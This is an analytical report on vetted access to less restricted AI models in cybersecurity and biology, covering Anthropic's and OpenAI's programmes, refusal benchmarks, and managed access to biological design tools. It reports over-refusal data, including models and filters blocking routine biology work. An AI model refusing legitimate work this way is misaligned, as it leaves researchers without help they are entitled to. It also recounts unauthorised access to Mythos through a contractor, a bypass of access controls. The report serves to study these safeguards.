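Under the earlier programme, a customer with zero data retention had to create a separate workspace with storage turned on. The exemption for internal work is now open to organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, and it covers every model in the programme. In its guidance, Anthropic tells customers on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service to ask their account team about an exemption, but doesn't give the criteria.

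Bedrock does not yet support human review of flagged requests, which Anthropic normally requires. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention, so it does not store requests from anyone using the programme there.

Anthropic plans to use a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to reduce the conflict. The system will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls and run automated monitoring there. This would avoid collecting many companies' secrets in one place. But if the monitoring raises an alarm, Anthropic's investigators may need the suspect's cooperation to see the full record. The system was not yet generally available when Anthropic published its current guidance.

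### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 had received a high or critical rating by October. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation could be too high if the partners that answered had the most to report.

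All of these numbers count discoveries. There is much less evidence on repairs, and it comes mostly from individual organisations. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in a previous version. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, but CyberScoop does not report how many it fixed. The same article mentions more than 2,100 repairs in three weeks with Claude Security. The product ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8 at the time, so those repairs don't show a benefit from restricted access to Mythos.

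In an early Anthropic scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical. By early June, independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, a little over a quarter, and confirmed more than 90% of the ones they checked. Work piled up after the scan because someone still had to verify the remaining findings, report them to each project, write fixes that broke nothing else and persuade users to install them.

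Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a partner has found but not repaired, and the partner now has a document describing it. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that repair had become the bottleneck and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In October, when it launched a wider support programme called the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

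Judging the benefit of the restricted release would also require knowing how many of the serious flaws have been repaired on users' machines and how many the partners would have found with models already on sale. Mozilla's comparison bears on the second number and suggests a large improvement, although Mozilla examined a different version of Firefox each time. The comparison doesn't show whether a wider release would have helped defenders more than attackers.

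### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A handful of unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group belonged to a private online forum interested in unreleased AI models. They got in by using the access of one member, who worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and guessing where Anthropic had put the model. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

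Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Its members reportedly said they acted out of curiosity. The known harm was therefore limited, but this was luck, since Anthropic had not selected these people and a group with worse intentions might have gained access the same way.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The wording suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from the report rather than from its own monitoring.

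Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of its inquiry. Inblix's *White House Suspects China-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Powerful AI* reports that the group had access for two weeks before it was cut off. This fits the date of Bloomberg's report, but the Inblix item is brief and only summarises another outlet's story. It also mentions a White House investigation into whether a China-linked group had also reached Mythos, but gives no result.

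*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, who thought a leak was almost inevitable. Anthropic had approved only a few dozen organisations, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people inside them could probably use the model. Vetting an organisation establishes who signed the agreement but does not cover every employee, administrator and supplier who can reach the system, and each new organisation adds more of these people.

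The October programme's user caps, named teams and short-lived credentials reduce this risk among customers. Those rules would not have prevented the April incident, because the group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, which did not have to apply as a customer.

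## Access for biologists to less restricted language models

When biologists seek access to a less restricted model, developers look for an institution that already supervises hazardous biology. They can't rely on the promise that approved penetration testers make, to attack only systems whose owners have agreed to the test, because nobody owns a disease or can consent on behalf of everyone it might infect. A university or drug company that works with dangerous organisms normally has a committee that reviews risky experiments, laboratory safety staff, and limits on who can handle samples. It also has a lot to lose if an employee misuses a model.

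OpenAI's biology programmes admit only organisations, and Anthropic describes the customers of its biology programme as vetted organisations. Anthropic does let people on its personal subscription plans apply for the lowest tier of its cybersecurity programme.

Approval also gives biologists less access than it gives security teams. Approved security teams can get a model that answers nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, because they have to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Very few biologists need to design anything like a weapon, and a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software fix. OpenAI blocks requests for help with weapons, even from approved institutions.

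Institutional oversight is weaker evidence than it may seem, however, because a safety committee reviews planned experiments and would rarely see the questions a scientist types into a language model. Someone could do a lot of preparation on a computer before any experiment needed approval. OpenAI therefore also asks institutions how they will supervise use of the model.

### OpenAI's programmes for research institutions

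The earliest programme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application from their account representative. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects. It considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, and OpenAI continues to monitor them for abuse.

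On 16 April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI at first limited access to qualified business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early customers included the drug company Moderna and the Allen Institute, a research non-profit. On 11 September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. The company also sponsors access for trusted developers of biodefence tools, such as models of how epidemics spread.

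Applicants for GPT-Rosalind must show that their research is legitimate and has a clear public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, they also need a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and one person accountable for safety. They may give access only to people with a defined and approved need, and must be able to withdraw it promptly. After submitting the form, applicants complete a government ID check and provide basic information about the business.

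Institutions that OpenAI turned down for access to GPT-Rosalind could still do a lot of AI-assisted biology. On LABBench2, a test of research tasks such as searching the literature and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. OpenAI also gave every user a free plug-in that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a separate application for those general models. It requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A postdoctoral researcher who wants help with a vaccine project can prove who she is and where she works, but she probably cannot sign for her university, so an official has to take responsibility for the application. This makes it harder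 to use an employer's name without its knowledge, but it also makes her project depend on the university's administration.

The test of mission is more useful for institutions with narrow missions. If a cancer hospital applied to study livestock diseases, OpenAI would have an obvious reason to ask questions. A large university's mission covers almost any biology, so the test would exclude very little there.

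The university must then confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, baseline controls on insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The controls might include regular reviews of who has access and, where appropriate, background checks. The university also promises to tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, which helps only if it notices the problem. OpenAI relies largely on the university's own assurances, though it can demand supporting documents before approval and at any time afterwards. A five-person biotechnology company might struggle to provide the same controls, even if it is just as trustworthy.

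OpenAI allows only the uses described in the approved application. These can be fairly broad. OpenAI's examples include vaccine development, public-health work, supervised teaching and the assessment of life-science companies. False information in the application is a material breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Most customers must cover the cost of third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms, but government bodies that cannot legally accept this condition are exempt.

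OpenAI does not appear to have published its acceptance rate or a list of the requests that approval allows. It is also unclear whether the newer application replaces the special access programme or runs alongside it.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic first restricted biology on its strongest public model and then built a way to bypass the restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, at its release in June 2026, routed certain biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, in the trade publication pharmaphorum, described a swift backlash from AI researchers.

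*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change probably helped more biologists than any vetting programme could, because they did not have to apply. But researchers who develop vaccines or antivenoms work in the areas that stayed blocked.

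Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) described an access programme for professional biologists that the company was building with the US government. The first participants had already enrolled. In the same announcement, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and said it would verify the principal investigators who lead the research groups. That verification is for the subscription offer, so groups that pass it should not expect the model to block fewer of their requests.

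By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in drug discovery. It uses Mythos scores for tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the public model's safeguards apparently still interfere with some ordinary pharmaceutical work. Anthropic gives no Fable score for this test, so a drug company cannot tell how much it would gain by applying.

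The 30-day storage of Mythos requests also applies to biologists, and Anthropic mentions no exemption for them like the one available to some cybersecurity customers. A company might therefore hesitate to send the model unpublished drug candidates.

Much less is public about this programme than about its cybersecurity counterpart. Anthropic does not appear to have said what evidence it requires, whether there are tiers or limits on users, or how long a decision takes. Applicants cannot easily tell whether a small laboratory or a foreign institute would qualify.

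### Which questions approval should unlock

A developer that trusts an institution still has to decide which questions the institution's researchers may ask. SecureBio designed BioTIER partly to help with this decision. BioTIER measures whether a model will answer a prompt, unlike the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures what the model knows. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand, and SecureBio included a prompt only if expert reviewers approved it by consensus in three rounds of review.

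The prompts fall into three sets, according to who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Kind of content | General public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining the most dangerous pathogens, evading checks on DNA orders | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use | 149 | Detailed laboratory methods for engineering, growing or measuring viruses | Refuse | Answer |
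| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Answer | Answer |

The first set covers a tiny part of biology, so refusing it to everyone should inconvenience few people. Those few would include some public-health scientists, because the set includes assessing whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic, and they have good reasons to ask about that. SecureBio makes one exception, for biosecurity specialists who pass additional in-depth vetting and need to measure what a model can still do after its developer has added safeguards.

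Vetting makes a difference for the second set because a vaccine laboratory may need these methods every week, but they would also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. SecureBio labels the prompts that concern select agents, the pathogens and toxins under special government controls, so that a developer can keep blocking those prompts and allow the rest.

Experts could reasonably draw these lines elsewhere. *BioTIER* describes the risk threshold as currently a gradient, and a fixed list of topics cannot show whether a series of permitted answers adds up to a forbidden one. The list gives a developer something definite to put in an access policy, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not published for their own programmes. SecureBio shares the prompts only with AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request them, according to its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness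 with BioTIER*.

### What 52 models refused

SecureBio gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. It tested the models as the public would encounter them, so they should have refused the first two sets of prompts and answered the third. Three smaller AI models judged by majority vote whether each response contained what the user had asked for. A partial answer with a warning counted as an answer.

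DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Sonnet also answered the fewest harmless prompts, 76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless questions that the strictest Claude models refused were borderline, such as general questions about biosafety or bioweapons. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

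A model can refuse more risky prompts with little change in how it handles harmless ones. SecureBio retested four models on 2 July, some weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the risky prompts, up from 45.5%, and its score on the harmless ones had barely changed. Google had apparently added a filter outside the model, because almost all of the refusals now came from the API. Over the same period, the refusal rate on risky prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. Within weeks, the first scores would have misled a customer or regulator about three of the four models.

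One theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. SecureBio does not name it for safety reasons.

Anyone refused by one model can also try another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The highest refusal rate among open-weight models in the study was 47.1%. Reflection AI later reported 64.6% for its open-weight Beam, but anyone who downloads such a model can try to train the refusals away. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. If so, vetting biologists for access to a closed model keeps its extra capability from the public for only a few months.

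The scores are an imperfect measure of danger because SecureBio did not grade whether the answers were correct or complete. Many of DeepSeek's 379 answers may be useless to an attacker. SecureBio also asked each question once per run, without follow-ups, and has not yet tested how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

The combined refusal score is also the wrong target for a verified researcher's account. A model that followed SecureBio's policy perfectly for such a user would refuse the 249 prompts in the first set and answer the 149 in the second. It would score about 63%, which a model could also get by refusing the same share of prompts at random. Developers would need to report the two sets separately to show that a trusted-access programme works as intended. SecureBio did not test any accounts with verified access.

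### The cost to working biologists

Scientists now want AI to do more than answer short questions. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that open data files, run software and work through a problem in several steps. If a safeguard blocks any one step, the whole task can fail.

Fourteen experts wrote the tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words, such as "toxin" in a project that resembles antivenom development. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional requests that sound ordinary but have a hazard hidden in the attached data. For example, an agent might receive a standard request to help produce a dangerous protein and be able to discover the danger only by analysing the protein's sequence.

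Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models in 16 configurations, each combining a model with the software that lets it use files and tools. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Claude Opus models were the strictest on both kinds of task.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had processed the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Providers can relax a filter for a single account more easily than they can change the model's own refusals, so an approved laboratory could avoid much of the disruption if the provider trusted it enough.

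Wintermute and colleagues suggest that filters react to wording more than to the underlying biology, citing a correlation of 0.91 across 16 configurations between refusal rates on the two kinds of task. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a generally strict filter would refuse more of both kinds, whatever it reacted to. Also, 8 of the configurations used Claude models, so they were far from independent.

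The experts' choice of words also partly determined the result. They took routine tasks that were often full of warning signs and wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious ones, so any filter sensitive to vocabulary would do badly. The test shows that such filters can block routine tasks and allow red-team ones, but it cannot show how often they fail in ordinary use, because nobody knows what share of biologists' real requests resemble these tasks.

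Not every refusal of a routine task is a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues say that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that developers may legitimately set different thresholds. Some of the tasks would probably fall into BioTIER's middle set, which SecureBio wants models to refuse for the public. This helps explain why most models rarely refuse the harmless questions in BioTIER but cause heavy disruption in BioSecBench-Refusal. A student asking about viruses in general will seldom notice the safeguards that a virologist analysing data from a real pathogen may run into daily.

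Letting the model judge requests may work better than filtering words, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 and Grok agents refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks when told to decide whether each task was acceptable, compared with 13% when given only the task. In one configuration, though, GPT-5.5 refused 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Filters stopped so many runs that few of the models' own decisions were left to compare.

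LatchBio, which produced the benchmark with the firm American Wetware, has a commercial interest in the subject. LatchBio's *Scaling AI in Biology Responsibly* advertises safety audits and "Agentic KYC", automated checks of identity and legitimacy for AI developers and companies that make DNA. Evidence that filters obstruct honest scientists and miss hidden hazards makes these customer checks easier to sell. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* recounts that Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the paper's senior authors, had also complained of daily frustration with AI models in his own bioengineering work. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but outsiders can't readily check them because the public release contains only two example tasks, and LatchBio and American Wetware restrict access to the full set of 107.

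## Biological design tools and sensitive research data

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences and virus genomes. They predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one, and they return sequences, shapes or scores instead of advice. Unlike language models, they cannot decline a request. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that these models cannot recognize a user's intent, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Developers can control who uses a tool and who gets a copy, and the owners of sensitive data can control who trains models on it.

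The tools are already useful in drug research. In May 2026 the American non-profit Biohub (2026) released the protein model ESMFold2, which it had used to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs worked in the laboratory, and the computer search took days instead of months or years.

Biohub is a large organisation, but small academic groups build many of these tools and usually have nobody to vet users. They also have little reason to start, since vetting would mean more work and less recognition. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees argues that such committees took years to recognise open-source software, and that most still would not give similar credit for a restricted release.

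### Four risk levels and two forms of access

In January 2026 the non-profit NTI published guidance for these developers, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It proposes that the check on a user should depend on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user gets. More than 30 experts, including people who build such tools, contributed through interviews, a workshop and comments.

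A developer can release a model's code, training data and weights separately. The code shows the method and may be enough for a reviewer to judge what is new about it. A skilled user who also has the training data can build an equivalent model, if they can afford the computing power. Releasing the weights, or parameters, spares users that expense, but the developer can then no longer control the model.

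Developers can instead offer access through a hosted interface, or API, which keeps the model on a server that they or a partner control. Carter and Butchello recommend a weaker check for hosted access than for downloading the same tool.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use the hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
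| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

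Developers choose a level by comparing their tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight types of biological tool. Three features can raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established method exists for choosing a level. A full assessment would need people who understand how weapons programmes work and what obstacles they face, and few laboratories have access to such people. Developers also have an incentive to choose a low level, because it means less work and easier publication.

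ESMFold2 shows how uncertain the grading can be. As a predictor of protein interactions, it resembles the example for level 1. But it is also a general model and has produced working proteins with little similarity to known ones, and these features could put it at a higher level. Biohub tested it on human drug targets, so the results are only weak evidence of what it could do with a pathogen. Biohub released it openly, which the framework would allow only at level 1.

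### One tool at level 3

The virus in the level 3 example is an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists commonly use to carry genes into patients' cells. A patient's existing immunity to the virus can interfere with the treatment, so a tool that designs variants to evade that immunity could help. The same ability would be dangerous if it worked for a virus that causes serious disease. Carter and Butchello place the tool at level 3 partly because it is unlikely to generalise to other viruses.

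Suppose a gene-therapy researcher wants to use the tool through the developer's website. The developer automatically checks her email address or phone number and confirms that she belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation of her affiliation would help to show this. If the developer doesn't know her institution, it can look for a website or other public information.

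If the user wants to download the model, the developer should also establish her identity with more certainty by calling her or checking a government ID. The developer then looks for evidence that she is part of the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or an entry in ORCID, a register of researchers. If a training course on preventing misuse is available, she should have completed it. She should also have a reason to use the tool, but none of the suggested checks directly tests that reason.

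A download at level 4 requires the user to show a legitimate reason for wanting the model. The developer would check grant documents and the institution's support or oversight, and contact a colleague who knows about the project. Even at this level, Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons whenever possible. Otherwise, other scientists could not examine the most dangerous models.

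### How hosting can widen access and lower risk

A free download is of little use to a biologist who has no suitable computer or does not know how to install and run the model. A hosted version supplies the computing power and can let biologists run the model through a simple web page. Several people interviewed for the framework cited the Galaxy Hub, which gives biologists access to many data-analysis tools in this way. Some hosts also let users adapt a model with their own data without giving them its weights.

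A host can also monitor and restrict how people use the tool, which is impossible once they have downloaded it. Even a count of requests can reveal an unusual user, whom the host can ask for further proof of identity. The host can flag a request for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, or refuse to return the result. A basic check of users can keep out automated programs, including language models that try to use the tool on someone's behalf.

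A host cannot always recognise a dangerous design. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do, and that novel threats evade filters designed around known ones. They propose a three-tier know-your-customer scheme in which research institutions vouch for their own scientists. This would save a small laboratory from investigating every applicant, but it would make access harder for scientists whose institutions are unknown or unwilling to vouch for them.

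Hosting a tool costs money for as long as the service runs, whereas a laboratory only has to upload a file once. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms that would vet users for many tools at once. Some foreign scientists might not be able to use such a platform if the US government ran it. One interviewee also warned that scientists may not want to identify themselves if they fear that their research interests will lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

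### Conditions on passing a model on

Vetting the first user achieves little if that user can give the model to anyone else. At level 1, an ordinary open-source licence that lets copies circulate freely is acceptable. At level 2, the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users, which makes each recipient responsible for vetting the next. At levels 3 and 4, it should forbid any further sharing. Carter and Butchello suggest that users sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it on a web page, and that it require them to keep any built-in safeguards. A developer who does not want to rely on users' promises can put the weights in a protected computing environment from which users cannot export them.

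Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is already available both as a hosted version and as a restricted download. In May 2024, Google DeepMind offered most of the model's capabilities free through a website. Later that year, after criticism of this arrangement, it also released the code and weights, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The weights are for non-commercial use by bodies such as universities, research institutes, government agencies and news organisations.

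According to Google's *AlphaFold 3*, applicants for the model's weights fill in a form, and Google decides at its sole discretion whether to grant access. It usually aims to reply within two or three business days. Boston University tells its researchers that the form asks for the organisation's public website and whether the applicant will give colleagues access. Users may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. The University of Hong Kong, in its guide *AlphaFold 3*, tells each researcher to request and download a personal copy.

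This form mainly separates non-commercial users from commercial ones. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) concluded that the company could release the model safely, so approval does not mean that anyone has examined an applicant's work for biological risk. The example shows that a large company can handle individual requests quickly and forbid recipients from sharing copies.

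EvolutionaryScale divided access to its protein model ESM3 by model size. It offered ESM3 through a hosted interface and released a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. The company joined Biohub in 2025, and Biohub now offers the successor models openly and on its hosted platform.

On that platform, users must apply for approval to work with restricted keywords or sequences, and Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says the review may take up to 30 days. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids users from reconstructing sequences of concern or bypassing its filters. But the platform's filters don't apply to people who run the open models on their own computers, so the downloaded models are less restricted than the hosted version, which is the opposite of what Carter and Butchello recommend.

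### Experience with managed access

Carter and Butchello studied six unnamed organisations that had introduced managed access or were considering it. The arrangements differed widely. A small foundation that shares datasets had mostly dealt with people it already knew, who asked by email and received a password and a key. It removed sequences that matched known pathogens or toxins to make the rest easier to share.

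One US national laboratory published some of its tools, shared others with vetted collaborators, and allowed outsiders to use its most advanced systems only on site and under supervision. A group at another national laboratory did not give outsiders its detailed epidemic model. When a federal agency had a question, the group ran the model and explained the results in briefings. This kept control with people who understood the model, but it limited how much anyone could use it and left few journals willing to publish the results.

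The national laboratories had computers, lawyers and procedures for checking collaborators, while smaller organisations struggled with hosting bills, staff time and legal fees. Several organisations wanted a standard licence for biological AI tools, because none existed. An organisation that combines databases from several sources may have to follow different rules for each, on matters such as patents, publication rights, privacy and export controls. The foundation spent significant time and money on lawyers because one agreement did not suit everyone who contributed data.

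Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for licence templates for each risk level. Small laboratories would then not have to write their own rules on copying and misuse, although a template cannot settle every question about who owns the data. Judd (2026) finds similar fragmentation in data held by US federal agencies, even though data management plans are required. Judd proposes shared federal infrastructure with graded controls.

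Another difficulty is that most journals require authors to make data and tools openly available. Several organisations had to negotiate over what they could withhold. A developer may therefore have to choose between protecting a model and publishing in a good journal, unless the journal accepts that managed access is enough for others to check the work.

### Bias against less established institutions

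Legitimacy checks often favour people at wealthy, well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello warn that such checks can exclude scientists at newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A virologist at a recently founded institute in a small country may have few publications, no money for international conferences and an email provider that the developer does not recognise. None of this is evidence that she is dangerous, and she may be one of the first people to need a vaccine-design tool if an outbreak begins nearby.

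The people interviewed proposed that developers accept different kinds of evidence, have a person review unusual cases, and provide free or cheap access to all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello list a reasonable explanation as an alternative to an institutional email address or a record of publications. Such an explanation would help the virologist, but it is also the easiest kind of evidence for an impostor to invent. If the tool is dangerous enough, the developer could confirm her story with a colleague or a local health agency, which takes more effort but does not require her to be well known.

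They also want platforms to apply transparent criteria consistently, which is difficult to combine with flexible judgement. A fixed list is easier to apply fairly but may exclude honest scientists its author did not foresee. A reviewer with discretion can make an exception for one person and refuse another in the same position. A published list of acceptable alternatives, with written reasons for each refusal, would reduce both problems.

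The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is trying to solve this problem for a global system. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes an AI platform that will connect pathogen surveillance, vaccine design and regulatory applications. Users will face stricter verification for more dangerous data and tools. The same access system will protect clinical records, human genomes and commercial secrets, so CEPI doesn't have to build a separate one for biosecurity.

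In March 2026, CEPI discussed the plan with experts at a workshop in Nairobi that it hosted with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to reflect local circumstances, under a governing body that represents the people affected. CEPI also promises clear and objective criteria set in advance. Technical development is only beginning, so nobody knows yet whether the platform can both account for local circumstances and apply such criteria during an emergency. The platform is not an independent endorsement of NTI's framework, because Carter co-wrote the framework and advises CEPI.

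### What the framework borrows from DNA suppliers

Biologists can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. These suppliers also check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research purpose is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

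Carter and Butchello adopted DNA suppliers' practice of making checks stricter as the risk rises. The affiliation check at level 2 resembles the check for an ordinary DNA order. The checks at levels 3 and 4 resemble those for an order that matches a pathogen or toxin, but DNA suppliers often also ask for documents about the institution and a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello consider weaker checks acceptable for software because a design tool does not supply physical material. They suggest additional oversight for tools that control laboratory robots.

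A DNA supplier decides on each order, but a person who downloads a model can use it for any number of projects without asking again. The framework's lighter checks therefore depend partly on suppliers catching dangerous designs later. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that updated screening software was still likely to flag hazardous orders that AI had altered, but they expect it to become less effective as design tools improve.

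### Microsoft's restricted study data

An earlier study by the same group, published in *Science* in October 2025, led to one of the first access schemes of this kind. Microsoft researchers and their partners found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that suppliers' screening software failed to recognise. They worked on the problem confidentially for ten months and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted improved software.

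The researchers then had to decide what to do with the data and software behind it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) reports that they consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to make public.

Microsoft chose to restrict access to the material and gave the task to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS was launched in 2024 and provides free, open-source software for screening DNA orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The data and code are divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

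Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and is supposed to admit only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Before receiving anything, approved applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to their request and bars them from disclosing the material. Access can vary with the request, so an applicant who needs only a summary of the results can get less than one who wants to test new screening software.

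Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews permanently. The scheme allows material to be released when the risk declines, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. These arrangements make access less dependent than in some schemes on one laboratory's current grant or one employee's willingness to answer emails. Microsoft does not give the size of the endowment and does not appear to have published how many people have applied or been refused.

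One case study in the NTI framework closely matches this release, although Carter and Butchello do not name the organisation. The organisation expected to spend staff time verifying each user, and it wanted templates for data agreements and guidance on matching checks to risks. The endowment can pay for the staff time, but it does not make it easier for the committee to judge an unfamiliar applicant.

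IBBIS also has an interest in the study, because its staff took part in the research, yet a scientist who doubts the results needs its approval to examine the restricted data. Microsoft describes the reviewers as an expert committee but does not name them or mention a right of appeal. There is no sign that IBBIS has excluded critics, but an outside member with authority to review refusals would make the arrangement easier to trust.

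*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Wittmann and colleagues used the arrangement again for their 2026 study, withholding the supplementary data and directing readers to IBBIS. As with SecureBio's licensed tests, however, the owner has limited means of detecting misuse once an approved person has a copy.

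### Biosecurity Data Levels

Other researchers want to control some kinds of data before anyone trains a model on them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles laboratory "biosafety levels", but the numbers do not correspond. Nearly all biological data would remain open at level 0.

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Access control | Examples of safeguards |
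|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access records, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of potentially pandemic animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Verified identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environment |
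| BDL-4 | Changes that make potentially pandemic human viruses more dangerous than known forms | Screening in advance | Secure environment, stricter identity checks |

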